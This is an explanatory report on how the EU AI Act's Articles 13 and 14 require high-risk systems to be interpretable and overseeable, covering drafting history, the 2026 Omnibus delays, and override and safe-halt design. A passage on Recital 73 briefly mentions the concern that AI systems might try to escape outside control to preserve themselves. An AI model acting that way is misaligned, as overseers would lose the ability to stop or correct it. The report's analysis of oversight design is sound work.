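# Human oversight and transparency by design under the EU AI Act: what must be built in and how it is assessed

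## What do the EU rules mean by an AI system that people can understand and stop?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two of its articles concern the design of riskier AI systems. Article 13 requires companies to make a system's operation transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output. Article 14 requires them to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, including by overruling or stopping it. Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the others.

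*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Plenty of ordinary software does not meet this definition and so falls outside the Act.

### Product-safety law, applied to AI

The EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices on a common pattern. A law sets the safety requirements, and the manufacturer shows that the product meets them before selling it. European technical standards give the details. Public authorities check products on the market and can order them withdrawn. The AI Act follows this pattern, and it protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety.

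A high-risk system must therefore meet the requirements before it goes on the market or into service, even if no one has used it yet. This timing follows the European Commission's interpretation of the law in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The requirements the Act places on a system depend on its risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides into four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but subject to most of the Act's requirements. For a third group, which includes chatbots, the Act mainly requires disclosure, and it does not regulate the many remaining systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and regulates them by capability,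 according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk AI systems, so they don't cover a system outside that category, even if it is opaque. They are part of a set of requirements that also covers risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. A software firm that sells a tool for sorting CVs is a provider, and an employer that uses it to fill vacancies is a deployer. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes employees who act under their employer's instructions and control,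 so the employer's recruiters are not deployers.

An employer can take on the provider's obligations if it puts its own trademark on a high-risk tool or substantially modifies it. So can a company that starts using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose.

### The two design duties, and why each needs the other

Human oversight means that people supervise a system while it is in use and can understand, disregard, correct or stop it. A recruiter using the CV tool should be able to put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, ignore the ranking for a whole vacancy, or switch the tool off. Switching it off should also leave it in a safe state, where it causes no further harm. For instance, the tool might hold the remaining applications for a person to read instead of sending the rejections already in its queue.

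Transparency by design means building a system from the start so that its users can interpret its output and know its limits. The CV tool might show which qualifications raised or lowered each score. The provider must supply instructions for use, and might warn in them that the tool scores foreign diplomas less accurately than domestic ones.

Both duties reflect a worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a machine's output. An example is a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. A recruiter with a ranked list of three hundred applications faces the same temptation, and Article 14 singles out systems like this that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

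*Article 13* and *Article 14* each link the two duties. The Commission's online version of *Article 14* lists what an overseer must be able to do, with interpreting the output directly before overriding it. *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, including the technical means that help a deployer interpret the output.

Suppose the CV tool gives an applicant 34 points out of 100 and no further information. The recruiter can overrule the score but has no grounds for doing so, because it could reflect either a missing licence that the job requires or two years of parental leave. The European Commission says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether, for example, a job applicant was unfairly disadvantaged.

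Now suppose the tool does report, accurately, that it deducted points for the parental leave. This explanation doesn't help the applicant, because the tool has already emailed the rejection and gives the recruiter no way to reopen the case.

An emergency stop depends less on understanding the system. Someone who smells gas can shut off a boiler without knowing what its software was calculating, because they only need to notice that something is wrong. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor a system and detect anomalies as well as interpret its output. Interpreting a single output matters most where people review decisions one at a time, as in hiring, lending and public benefits.

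### A different kind of transparency: Article 50

The Act also uses "transparency" for duties that have little to do with interpreting an output. Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that machines can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them or sort them into categories by biometric data.

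Article 50 protects people who interact with an AI system or encounter its output, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 13 provides information to the deployer of a high-risk system, but not to the people the system assesses. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would probably fall under both articles. The applicants would learn that they were talking to a machine, and the employer would receive the information needed to interpret the chatbot's assessments.

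The timetables differ too. Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Companies that breach the rules can already be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, while the duty to make a high-risk system interpretable is still a year or more away.

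### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 determines whether Articles 13 and 14 will apply to a system. It contains two separate tests, one for regulated products and one for particular uses.

An AI system must meet two conditions under the product route. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances, among other things. Second, the product must require assessment by an independent body before sale. AI in a robot that assists surgeons is a typical candidate.

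A component can count as a safety component even if its purpose is not safety. The European Commission gives two examples from household heating. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

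The Digital Omnibus has since added a similar distinction to the law. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation or quality control are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also excludes products that need independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

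Machinery was once the obvious example of this route but no longer fits it well. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I to avoid overlap between the two laws. For products in that section, the sector's own legislation has to contain the AI requirements.

The second route runs through Annex III, which lists uses of AI in eight areas:

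- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves one of the specific uses that the annex lists, such as selecting job applicants, evaluating students' learning or judging a person's creditworthiness.

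This test depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. This gives providers considerable control over their own classification, which the European Commission tries to limit. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts the exclusion. This reading goes somewhat beyond the definition itself, and a provider of a general-purpose assistant might well contest it.

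The draft guidelines also assess several AI systems as one system when together they materially influence a decision about an individual, so splitting a system into harmless-looking parts does not change the assessment. The guidelines apply the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions.

### A person in the process does not lower the category

Many systems in the Annex III areas only advise, and a person takes the final decision. The European Commission's position is that such a system can still be high-risk. Classification depends on what the system is for, and adding a reviewer does not change that. For example, a CV-ranking tool is still a tool for selecting applicants even if a recruiter approves every rejection.

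If having a human reviewer were enough to take a system out of the high-risk category, the rule would also undermine the review it relied on. Article 14 is meant to make reviewers effective by requiring a system that they can understand and overrule. The provider would escape that requirement, and nobody would have to check whether the reviewer could do the job.

Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, and it gives four conditions, any one of which is enough. The way people and software share the work may help a provider show that the software's part is small. The draft guidelines read all four conditions narrowly:

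| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a completed text | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier practice, for quality control | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
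| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case at hand |

The exemption depends on whether the software evaluates the individual case. Software that scores, ranks or recommends does not qualify, even if a human signs off at the end.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or economic situation. The draft guidelines give the example of a system that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions. It could have qualified under the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk. By the same reasoning, most tools that rank job applicants could not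 use the exemption.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document the assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks for it.

All of this detail still rests on draft guidelines. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on Article 6, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. Its consultation page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gave 23 July as the closing date for comments, with formal adoption to follow. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December 2026.

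Even the final version will not bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The examples may well change after the consultation, but the position on human involvement looks less likely to, because it follows closely from the law. Article 6 mentions human review only once, in the third exemption, and makes purpose the test for everything in Annex III.

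## Where did the requirements come from, and how has the text changed since the 2021 proposal?

### From ethics advice to a draft law

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the idea of human oversight back to the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy. The Commission did not use the term in the strategy, but it wanted people to be able to retrace the steps behind a system's decisions. It also set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines' seven requirements include "human agency and oversight" and "transparency".

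The guidelines described three ways of arranging oversight:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

The expert group thought human intervention in every decision would often be neither possible nor desirable. It also saw oversight as one safeguard among several, so more testing could make up for weaker oversight. The AI Act does not allow providers this trade-off, because they must meet all of its requirements for high-risk systems. Griesel and Matschak find it unclear whether a provider that exceeds the other requirements could have somewhat lighter oversight.

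The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contained a related right that protects people from significant decisions taken solely by automated means. That right mainly creates duties for the organisation taking the decision, while Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act impose requirements earlier, on the company that builds the system.

In July 2020 the expert group turned its guidelines into a checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI). It asks developers, among other things, whether they have trained the people who exercise oversight, taken steps against over-reliance on the system, and provided a "stop button" or another procedure to abort an operation safely. It also asks whether they explain the system's decisions to users. ALTAI was voluntary and nobody checked the answers, but several of its questions have close counterparts in Article 14.

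In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that moved the discussion from ethics to legislation. It proposed that companies give clear information about a system's capabilities and limitations, much as Article 13 now requires. It also gave four examples of human oversight: a person approves an output before it takes effect, a person reviews a decision afterwards, people monitor a running system and can intervene or switch it off, or designers build in limits on when the system operates.

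The Commission presented its draft law on 21 April 2021. Articles 13 and 14 made transparency and oversight legal conditions for selling a high-risk system, but they did not generally require a person to approve outputs in advance or set how often someone should review them. Griesel and Matschak consider this a missed chance to set specific rules for particular sectors. The only firm number was in Article 14(5), which required two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it when a system identified people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

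### What Parliament and the Council changed

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, both had to agree to the law. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. After negotiating with the Council, Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

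The table compares the 2021 proposal and the European Parliament's 2023 amendments with the 2024 law. The Council's main contributions follow the table.

| Point | 2021 proposal | Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseers must grasp | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
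| Qualification of overseers' abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar procedure | Halt in a safe state, unless interference raises risks or harms performance | Halt in a safe state, with no such exception |
| Biometric identification | Two people confirm a match | Two people with competence, training and authority | The same, with an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum |
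| Explaining decisions | Users can interpret the output | Users can also explain decisions to the people affected | Deployers can interpret the output |

Nobody could have "fully" understood a complex system, as the 2021 proposal required. Griesel and Matschak point out that a user cannot reconstruct every unusual case in which a deep neural network might go wrong. The final text requires users to "properly" understand the system's "relevant" capacities and limitations, and the word "relevant" probably matters more than the change of adverb. For example, a recruiter has to know if a CV tool scores foreign diplomas less accurately, but not how it would handle applications in a language the employer never receives. The new standard is more realistic but vague, since the Act does not define "properly".

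The final Article 14(4) adds "proportionate" to the proposal's "appropriate", a change that both the Council and Parliament wanted. Parliament also wanted to qualify the basic duty in Article 14(1), so that systems would need effective oversight only "as proportionate to the risks". The negotiators left Article 14(1) unqualified and put a similar test in Article 14(3), which requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can therefore argue about which measures its system needs, but the system must still allow effective oversight.

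This test can also make the duty stricter. A system that acts with little human involvement may need stronger measures than one that only offers advice. Griesel and Matschak add that there is limited room to lower the standard, because every system under Article 14 is already high-risk.

A stop button alone can be dangerous. Griesel and Matschak give the example of a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where switching it off could be fatal. Under the final text the system must halt in a safe state, so the provider has to plan for what happens after the stop, perhaps by handing the task to staff or to a simpler device. ALTAI already included a question about aborting an operation "safely", but the 2021 proposal left the idea out.

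Griesel and Matschak regret that the negotiators dropped Parliament's exception for cases where human interference would do harm. Their medical example is fair, but the exception also covered interference that would "negatively impact the performance" of the system, so a provider could have left out the stop function by showing that its software usually outperformed people. The safe-state requirement deals with much of the medical problem without that loophole, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave some flexibility for the hardest cases.

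Parliament strengthened the two-person check by requiring competence, training and authority, and the final text also requires separate verification by each person. The exception came from the Council's side. Griesel and Matschak report that Czechia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, proposed one for border control. The exception in the Act also covers law enforcement, migration and asylum. It applies where the two-person requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so a police force cannot exempt itself.

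The exception could still remove most of the rule's practical effect, because police and border authorities are the most obvious users of remote biometric identification. A stadium operator would need two people to confirm a match, if data protection law allowed it to use the technology. The rest of Article 14 still applies to the exempted authorities, including the requirement that overseers be able to disregard the output.

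Parliament's version of Article 13 was far more demanding than the Commission's. Providers would have had to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable. It also would have required that users know in general how the system worked and what data it processed, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected.

The final Article 13 returns to the Commission's narrower aim of letting deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The provider must therefore disclose any such ability, but the article does not clearly require the provider to build one.

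Article 86 added a separate right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions, but they claim it from the deployer. An employer might therefore owe a rejected applicant an explanation while using a tool that its provider never designed to help give one. Parliament's wording would have connected the provider's design obligation to the deployer's obligation to explain.

The Act includes some of Parliament's smaller proposals. It replaces "user" with "deployer", and it requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs. The negotiators rejected Parliament's proposal to add environmental risks to those that oversight should reduce.

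### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), bears the date 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Articles 13 and 14 kept their wording but received new starting dates:

| Systems | Old date | New date |
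|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, blame late technical standards and guidance, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

The new dates also affect which systems will ever have to comply. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that if a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

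A CV tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without being subject to either design duty. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day. Shadow AI Watch, an anonymous website, argues that this creates a "race to market". It is unclear how many companies will hurry to launch before the deadline, since AI products change often and a significant redesign ends the exemption. The exemption is more limited for systems intended for public authorities, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

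**Machinery** is now in Section B of Annex I, so Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply directly to an industrial robot that is high-risk because of its safety functions. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. The robot's manufacturer should then face much the same duties under the machinery regulation, though there could be a gap in coverage if the Commission misses that date.

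Under the new **Article 2(13)**, the Commission can limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for high-risk products that remain in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The law for that product must already provide equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and the limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. The acts must name the systems and requirements concerned and define the scope of each limitation. Parliament or the Council can block an act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

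Articles 13 and 14 fall within this range, so the Commission could narrow them for some products. The requirement for instructions for use looks easier to narrow, because medical-device law already requires them. An equivalent may be harder to find for the duty to help a doctor notice automation bias or override a recommendation. Article 2(13) does not cover the Annex III uses, so the duties of a company selling CV-ranking software stay the same.

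The Omnibus also weakened a related rule on training. In 2023 Parliament wanted providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the negotiators chose a broader AI literacy duty, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 providers and deployers only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. Deployers must still give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, because the Omnibus did not amend Article 26.

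### The dispute over burden and enforcement

The lawmakers treated the burden on companies largely as a problem of timing, but the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the delay does not fix these faults. A provider that cannot comply today because there is no standard might still lack one when the new deadline arrives.

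Raposo praises the Omnibus for banning systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, because that rule addresses a specific and demonstrable problem. She does not want the EU to stop legislating on AI, but she wishes the rest of the law had also addressed problems of that kind. She also doubts that complicated rules protect fundamental rights well, since uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

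Her examples are unfinished standards, a shortage of qualified assessment bodies, the computing threshold for the most powerful AI models, and the supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes. None of them shows that Article 13 or Article 14 is too demanding. The drafting history suggests that the two parts of her complaint conflict, because making the duties lighter also made them less certain. The requirement that overseers "fully understand" a system was excessive but fairly clear. Its replacement is achievable, but a small company may need a lawyer to work out what "properly" and "proportionate" mean for its product.

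Some groups that want stronger protection oppose the delay. The Good Lobby, a non-profit advocacy organisation, writes that "a delay is not a solution" and that the Omnibus may have complicated matters further. According to Shadow AI Watch, the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticised the package in March for lacking a comprehensive impact assessment. The strongest argument against the delay is that people subject to decisions these systems inform, such as job applicants, go without the protection for at least the sixteen months that companies gain to prepare, and for longer if the employer uses an exempt system.

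The most prominent recent call for full enforcement concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to enforce these rules in full, using fines and removal from the market if necessary.

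The letter responds to cyberattack capabilities and loss-of-control incidents, which have little to do with a recruiter reading a score, but one of its arguments also applies to Articles 13 and 14. The signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Most providers of Annex III systems will also assess their own compliance, so an earlier starting date would achieve little unless the authorities could check their work.

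## What must be built in so that a person can intervene?

Article 14 is worded in general terms, and there is little official guidance on it. In its draft on classification, the European Commission promised further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Until those arrive, designers have the article, the recital that explains it, and non-binding guides. One such guide, from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), grew out of a national test programme for companies.

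### What counts as effective oversight

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a design that lets "natural persons", meaning human beings, oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Software can help with this oversight but cannot be the overseer. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", such as screens, alarms and controls. The 2021 proposal assigned part of the oversight to the "user", which could be a company, and Griesel and Matschak think the change to "natural persons" was a necessary clarification.

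The Act does not define "effectively". A chapter by Melanie Fink, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), looks at the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The provider controls only part of this. It can make a CV tool understandable, but it can't give a junior recruiter the authority to contradict a ranking that the head of personnel trusts.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

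- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- **Error detection:** a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** a person corrects the bad outputs and trusts the good ones, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone.

Article 14(2) requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. That calls for handover and error detection, but probably not for synergy. Recruiters who catch a CV tool's discriminatory rejections serve this aim even if they pick no better candidates than the tool would. It is unclear how much risk they have to remove. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, points out that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough".

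Under the same paragraph, oversight is mainly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider that knows its CV tool underrates foreign diplomas should first try to fix the tool with better data. If some of the problem remains, recruiters need a way to find the affected applicants and reopen their cases. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) follows the same order, starting with the risks that the provider has identified under Article 9 and then covering which oversight measure addresses them.

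AESIA's example is an insulin pump whose faulty sensor misreads a patient's blood, so that the AI proposes the wrong dose. A doctor is supposed to catch the error, but if the doctor's screen shows only the proposed dose and the false reading, the dose will look correct. The doctor needs other information, such as earlier readings or a warning that the sensor may be malfunctioning.

Oversight also has to cover misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. For example, a recruiter who has one afternoon to review three hundred applications may well treat a ranking as a cut-off and never open the bottom two hundred, regardless of the instructions for use.

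### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring system could build in a 24-hour delay before rejection emails go out, and could specify that a second recruiter at the employer checks fifty rejections each week.

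Article 14(4) limits the provider's choice of oversight measures, because the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to do five specific things. A deployer cannot add a missing undo function by writing a staff rule. The words "when technically feasible" may excuse a provider from building one particular measure, but they appear only in Article 14(3), and the basic duty in Article 14(1) has no such limit. On that reading, a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can oversee effectively, even if no known technique would solve the problem.

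Griesel and Matschak note that the deployer depends on the provider's work, because the overseer can do less if the provider omits a control or designs it badly. They consider the related duty in Article 9 weak. It requires the provider to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect of a deployer, but the provider can satisfy it with a reasonable guess and does not have to investigate.

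Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures that the provider specifies for deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) correctly finds that Article 14 itself does not oblige deployers to carry out these measures, but its conclusion that they need not do so in practice goes too far.

The measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act has no scale for autonomy. Griesel and Matschak suggest borrowing one from a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which runs from no automation to systems that can change their own goals without outside control. They add that a system may move up or down such a scale while in use, so providers and deployers would have to reassess the measures regularly.

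### Noticing that something is wrong

aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, sorts the five abilities in Article 14(4) into three groups: the overseer must be able to observe the system, be informed about it and control it. Almost all the engineering practices in the guide serve observation. A development team that follows common practice could therefore end up with an excellent dashboard and hardly any controls.

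**Monitoring**, in point (a), means understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations and watching for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a problem of detecting signals. The relevant information must be available in time, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Useful signals include a valid confidence estimate, a violation of the field's rules, or a shift in the pattern of outputs.

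Many faults are not visible in a single case. If a hiring tool rejects one nurse with a Romanian diploma, that is not evidence of a fault, but if it rejects nearly all such nurses over a month, there is reason to investigate. An interface that shows applications one at a time hides this pattern, so the provider should add a view of results over time and by group. Overseers also need a way to report the problems they find, because a recruiter can correct one score but cannot retrain the model.

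Gaube and colleagues deal with this by dividing oversight into layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient in real time, a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. *Recital 73*, the recital behind Article 14 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), adds that systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". An alarm that gives only an error code would do little to help an overseer make that decision.

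**Awareness of automation bias**, in point (b), is an odd design requirement because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. The provider only has to enable people to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, not prove that they avoid doing so. A warning banner might meet the wording, although people soon stop reading banners.

AESIA also proposes a more active measure, a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. In the pump example, the system suggests an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer can then see which doctors notice the error. AESIA wants this mode used only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. That limits what the test can measure, because a doctor is probably more alert in a training session than at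 the end of a night shift.

Baum and Laux suggest having the system alert people when their judgement departs from an independent benchmark, a method that also works in live use. For example, a CV tool could flag a recruiter who has accepted all of its last two hundred rankings.

**Interpretation**, in point (c), means reading the output correctly with the tools available, and it relies on the transparency duties in Article 13. An overseer who misreads a score of 34 as a percentile will intervene in the wrong cases, even if the controls are good.

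### Disregarding, overriding and reversing

Point (d) covers four acts that are easy to confuse. An overseer can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, disregard its output, override the output with their own decision, or reverse an output that has already taken effect.

A person can choose not to use the system only if there is another way to do the work. An employer that has dismissed its screening staff cannot realistically switch off its CV tool for a vacancy with a thousand applicants. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, observes that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, can determine whether such a human fallback exists in practice. The provider can at least ensure that its software accepts an application without a score.

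To disregard an output, the overseer must be able to stop it from taking effect. If another program uses the CV tool's score to schedule interviews, a recruiter's disagreement with the score doesn't affect the scheduling. The designer has to trace where each output goes and let the overseer block it there.

Overriding a credit refusal is fairly simple. The software must give the loan officer permission to change "refuse" to "approve" and must send the new decision to the bank's other systems. Timing still matters, because an applicant refused last week may have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

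A payment decision may be impossible to reverse. Suppose a public authority's system grants aid to families and transfers the money automatically. If it pays the wrong family, the authority can demand repayment, but the family may have spent the money on rent. If it wrongly refuses a family, the authority can pay the arrears later, but this will not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

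In such cases the provider has to let the overseer intervene earlier, for example by holding transfers for a day, requiring approval above a certain amount, or releasing a large batch in stages. Article 14 lists "disregard, override or reverse" as alternatives, so a payment does not have to be reversible if an overseer can stop it before it is sent. A "reverse" button gives the overseer no real power over a transfer that nobody can recover.

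AESIA also recommends logging both the action the system proposed or carried out and the one the person finally chose. This record makes it possible to trace and undo a wrong decision. It also shows when an overseer never disagrees with the system, which an employer would otherwise find hard to spot.

### Stopping in a safe state

Point (e) covers the system's operation as a whole, whereas an override changes one output. An overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

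Cutting the power at once can be the most dangerous way to stop a moving machine. A lift that halts between floors traps its passengers, so it should usually travel to the nearest floor and open its doors. A surgical robot that freezes mid-movement may leave an instrument pressed against tissue, so letting it finish withdrawing could be safer. The stop button in these products should start a controlled sequence suited to what the machine is doing at that moment. The provider therefore has to work out a safe state for each phase of operation.

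Some systems cannot be switched off safely. If an insulin pump stops, for example, the patient gets no insulin. A safer state might be a fixed dose that the doctor set earlier, together with an alarm.

Software that only processes files also needs a safe state. If the aid system stops partway through a monthly run, it will have paid some families and not others, and staff may not know which. A well-designed stop would finish or cancel the current case, hold the rest and produce a list for the staff.

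AESIA recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring any process that depended on the system. The continuity plan is good advice for every system, but immediate deactivation suits the aid system better than the robot. Article 14 requires a safe halt, which may take a few seconds longer.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking that an operator can take control "at any time during operation". This is stricter than the article, which requires only that people can intervene or interrupt. It could even increase the risk, because a safe handover depends on the person knowing what is going on, as Gaube and colleagues note. For example, an operator who takes over a moving machine after looking away for twenty minutes may control it less safely than the machine would have on its own.

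The stop function must also work when the AI system fails. Recital 73 says that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to the human operator. Griesel and Matschak connect this to the concern that some AI systems might try to escape outside control to preserve themselves. Ordinary faults would justify this on their own, because a crashed program cannot pass on a stop command. A separate controller that can cut the AI component's access to motors, payments or outgoing email avoids this problem.

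### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Writers on oversight often describe these arrangements as human in the loop, on the loop or in command, but they define the terms differently, which makes them less helpful. AESIA uses "in the loop" when a person validates each action beforehand. It uses "on the loop" when people review fully automated actions afterwards and can reverse them, which is narrower than the definition given by the Commission's expert group. It uses "in command" when people keep ultimate responsibility and take the critical decisions, and it expects this in every system.

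Baum and Laux propose a clearer test, based on what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could take effect without them, they are in the loop and act as a "gate". If the decision would go ahead anyway but they could prevent or change it, they are on the loop and act as a "switch". For example, a recruiter is a gate if a tool sends a rejection only after they click "approve", and a switch if it sends the rejection after an hour unless they object. The screens in these two cases might look almost identical.

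They divide "on the loop" further by timing. The table applies their categories to a self-driving car.

| Arrangement | Example | Can the person change the decision at hand? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The car changes lanes only after the driver confirms | Yes, nothing happens without them |
| On the loop, in real time | The car chooses a route and the driver can override it | Yes |
| On the loop, by periodic review | An engineer reads the weekly logs and adjusts the software | No, only later ones |
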